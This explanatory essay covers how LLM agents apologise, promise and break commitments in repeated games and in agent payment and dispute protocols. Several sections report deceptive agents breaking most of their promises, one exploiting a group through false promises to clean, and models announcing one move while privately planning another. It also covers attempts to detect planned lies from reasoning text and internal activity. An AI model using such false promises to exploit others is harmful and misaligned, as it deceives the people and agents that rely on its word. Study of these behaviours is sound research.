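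The researchers gave each agent one of three private instructions. Neutral agents were told to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents to do so without deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents to mislead others for their own gain. Each pairing played 15 games without messages and 15 in which each agent could send one sentence a round. An agent wrote its sentence after choosing its move, and its partner read it before the next round, so agents could use it to explain a defection as well as to promise cooperation.

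In one game without messages, cooperation between two neutral agents broke down after one defected in round 6 to test the other. They then retaliated and forgave at different times, so one kept defecting just as the other returned to cooperation. From round 20 until the end, both defected. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one added, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward." Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating after that.

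Overall, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defections 9% of the time without messages (95% confidence interval 5–14%) and 22% of the time with them (18–27%), which fits these two games. The intervals don't overlap. Messages made a return to cooperation more likely, but most mutual defections still led to another defection.

Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. A promise counted as broken if the agent intended not to cooperate, whether or not a random error then changed its move. A partner sees only the resulting move, so it will sometimes mistake a random error for a deliberately broken promise.

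If one agent in five is deceptive and the rest behave like the neutral agents, an agent that promises to cooperate and then visibly defects has about a 64% chance of being deceptive. After a second broken promise in a row, the chance is about 93%. In a two-player game, the partner can then stop cooperating with that agent. The deceptive agents averaged 1.69 points a round against neutral ones, compared with 2.33 for neutral agents playing each other.

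A program that searched the agents' written reasoning for words suggesting deception did no better than chance at separating planned lies from promises broken by accident. Another program, which read the model's internal activity as it chose its move, separated them perfectly, but that activity probably encodes the move itself, and the data included only 25 accidentally broken promises. An injured agent also can't inspect its partner's internal activity, though the partner's operator might be able to.

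Messages can also make an agent's play more consistent, regardless of what they reveal about its intentions. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four small models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. With free messages before each move, this fell to 18.9%, and agents cooperated more and earned more. Two of the models accounted for most of the change, because without messages they alternated between their two options almost every round. In models like these, a conciliatory message may help partly by making play more consistent.

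### Why messages helped a deceiver in a group

The Gemma agents also played a game in which four of them shared a supply of apples. In each round, an agent either harvested apples, which the harvesters divided among themselves, or cleaned up waste and got nothing. The harvest shrank once the waste passed a threshold. Waste increased by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so the group needed two cleaners in a typical round.

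The table shows average earnings per round when one deceptive agent joined three others:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each of three benevolent agents | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Deceptive agent | 3.92 | 7.87 |
| Each of three neutral agents | 2.03 | 1.21 |

When the agents could exchange messages, the honest ones cleaned in 71–78% of rounds, up from 62–63% without messages. This made more apples available, but the deceptive agent took all the extra apples and more, leaving fewer for the others. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, it had promised to clean, and these promises encouraged the others to keep cleaning.

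The lie worked because the honest agents couldn't punish only the liar. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with one partner, but an agent that stops cleaning the shared orchard reduces everyone's harvest, including its own. The messages also went to the whole group, so no single agent had a particular reason to challenge a broken promise. An agent could exploit an apology followed by "I'll clean next time" in the same way, unless the group could exclude or penalize it.

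### Announcements and broken commitments

Most apologies in these studies came with a promise about the next move. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how well models keep such promises when nothing has gone wrong yet. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, took turns announcing a move to the group, and then chose their actual moves.

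How often each model kept its word depended heavily on the game. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in one game and 96.7% in another. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. An agent that has kept its word in one kind of task may break it in another.

In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the deviation in more than 90% of cases. In a game where one player had to make a sacrifice for the group, however, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements matched a plan to deceive, so most were changes of mind.

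An agent can break its announcement without harming others. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill and each ordered a cheap or an expensive meal. Each scored 3 if all ordered the cheap meal and 2 if all ordered the expensive one. Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they broke their word but cooperated. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one.

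The harm came from mixing models that interpreted announcements differently. A single Llama agent grouped with four GPT agents tended to order the cheap meal when they announced that they would, but the GPT agents ordered the expensive one anyway. Llama averaged 0.82 points and the GPT agents 2.37. In a group with four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, because hearing more announcements gave it more false information to act on.

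When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude with GPT, the models became honest but not cooperative. Both began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive meal, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. Their scores stayed at 2 throughout. A record of kept promises helps predict an agent's moves, but a partner also needs to check what the agent promised to do.

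### An apology made by a move

An agent can also apologise without words, by making a move that benefits the other side. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* with two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. The agents were competing producers who each chose how much to produce. Every unit earned 15 points minus the total output of both producers, so each did better when the other produced less.

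The agents had settled on 3.75 units each, which earned them 28.1 points a round. In round 6, the researchers overrode one agent's choice and set its output to 5.625, the most profitable one-round deviation. The other agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, which they call an apology, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

The cut lost the offender more points than the original offence gained. Against a partner producing 3.75, an output of 2.5 earns 21.9 points, which is 6.2 less than cooperation, while the original deviation gains only 3.5. The injured agent earns 32.8 points while the offender holds back. This resembles the one-sided penance in contrite strategies.

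The result shows that a model can stop retaliating after a conciliatory move, but it gives little evidence about which part of the move mattered. The researchers describe one sequence and don't compare it with one in which the offender simply returned to 3.75 units. The prompt they print for another game in the study also includes instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation. If the producers had similar instructions, they were partly following them when they retaliated and forgave. The researchers also set the offender's output in both rounds, so it didn't choose to apologise.

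### What agents can report through current protocols

Agents that work for different owners increasingly communicate through shared protocols, which define the messages they can send and what each one means. Agent2Agent (A2A), for example, lets an agent hand a task to another and follow its progress. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. "Failed" means that the task finished with an error, so an agent would report the same state whether it made a mistake or received bad instructions.

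Commerce protocols cover remedies more fully. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which agents can use to place orders, lets a business record changes to an order after the purchase. UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) gives each change a type, a time and a status, with an optional amount and description. Typical types are refunds, returns, credits, disputes and cancellations. The type "refund" covers both a merchant's mistake and a customer's change of mind. A business could add its own type for admitted errors, but other companies' agents might not understand it.

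The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses more on proving what each party agreed to. Under its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user signs a mandate that sets out what an agent may buy, and merchants and payment companies return receipts, including error messages when a check fails. In a dispute, these records show what each party saw and approved, but the protocol leaves the handling of the dispute to others.

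Both sides could check these records, which would settle some of the disagreements that trap contrite agents. The records wouldn't show whether a correctly authorised purchase was what the user wanted.

Refunds can also work without any admission of fault. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, point out that the basic payment in x402, a protocol for agents that pay per request, is final, so a refund has to be a separate payment. Under their draft, a buyer's money would stay in escrow until the seller delivers. If the seller misses the deadline, the buyer can take the money back without anyone's consent. After delivery, the protocol's operator can issue full or partial refunds in amounts calculated from the seller's own rules.

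Like the contracts in *CoopEval*, this makes repair automatic for harms the parties foresaw. But total refunds can't exceed the original payment, so a buyer who misses a wedding because of a failed flight booking can recover only the fare.

The most detailed treatment of disputes is *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a single-author proposal that has not become a standard. It defines six messages: an agent's warning that something looks wrong, a formal complaint, evidence, the appointment of an arbitrator, a ruling, and an instruction to release, refund or divide the money. None of them lets a party admit fault or offer a settlement. Agents can send only the warning, because the proposal treats their owners as the parties to the dispute.

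Stone gives the example of an agent that books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a customer who wanted Portland, Oregon. The agent notices the mismatch and sends a warning. The customer agrees, files a complaint and pays a $25 fee. A panel of AI arbitrators finds the order ambiguous and returns $175 to the customer and half of the fee. The customer ends up $87.50 worse off. If the hotel's agent could have offered $175 as soon as it received the warning, the customer would have saved $12.50 and both sides would have avoided arbitration.

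The process is also too expensive for very small harms. Filing a complaint costs 10% of the transaction, with a minimum of $1. Customers get the fee back if they win, but they would have to risk a dollar to recover a few cents. Transactions in the lowest tier can't be disputed.

Legal responsibility probably explains some of the silence about fault. PayPal describes AP2 as holding the user, merchant or card issuer accountable, not the agent. An owner might not want its agent to admit a mistake if the owner could then have to pay for it. An agent's warning in Stone's proposal avoids this problem because it binds nobody, but for the same reason it doesn't entitle the injured side to anything.

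Two agents can still exchange an apology as ordinary content. The Agentic AI Foundation says an A2A message can contain free text or structured data, so an agent could describe its error, its next step and any payment it is offering. The protocol would deliver the message without giving it an agreed meaning. One model might treat the promised next step as binding while another treated it as non-binding, as Llama and GPT-5.2 did at the restaurant table.
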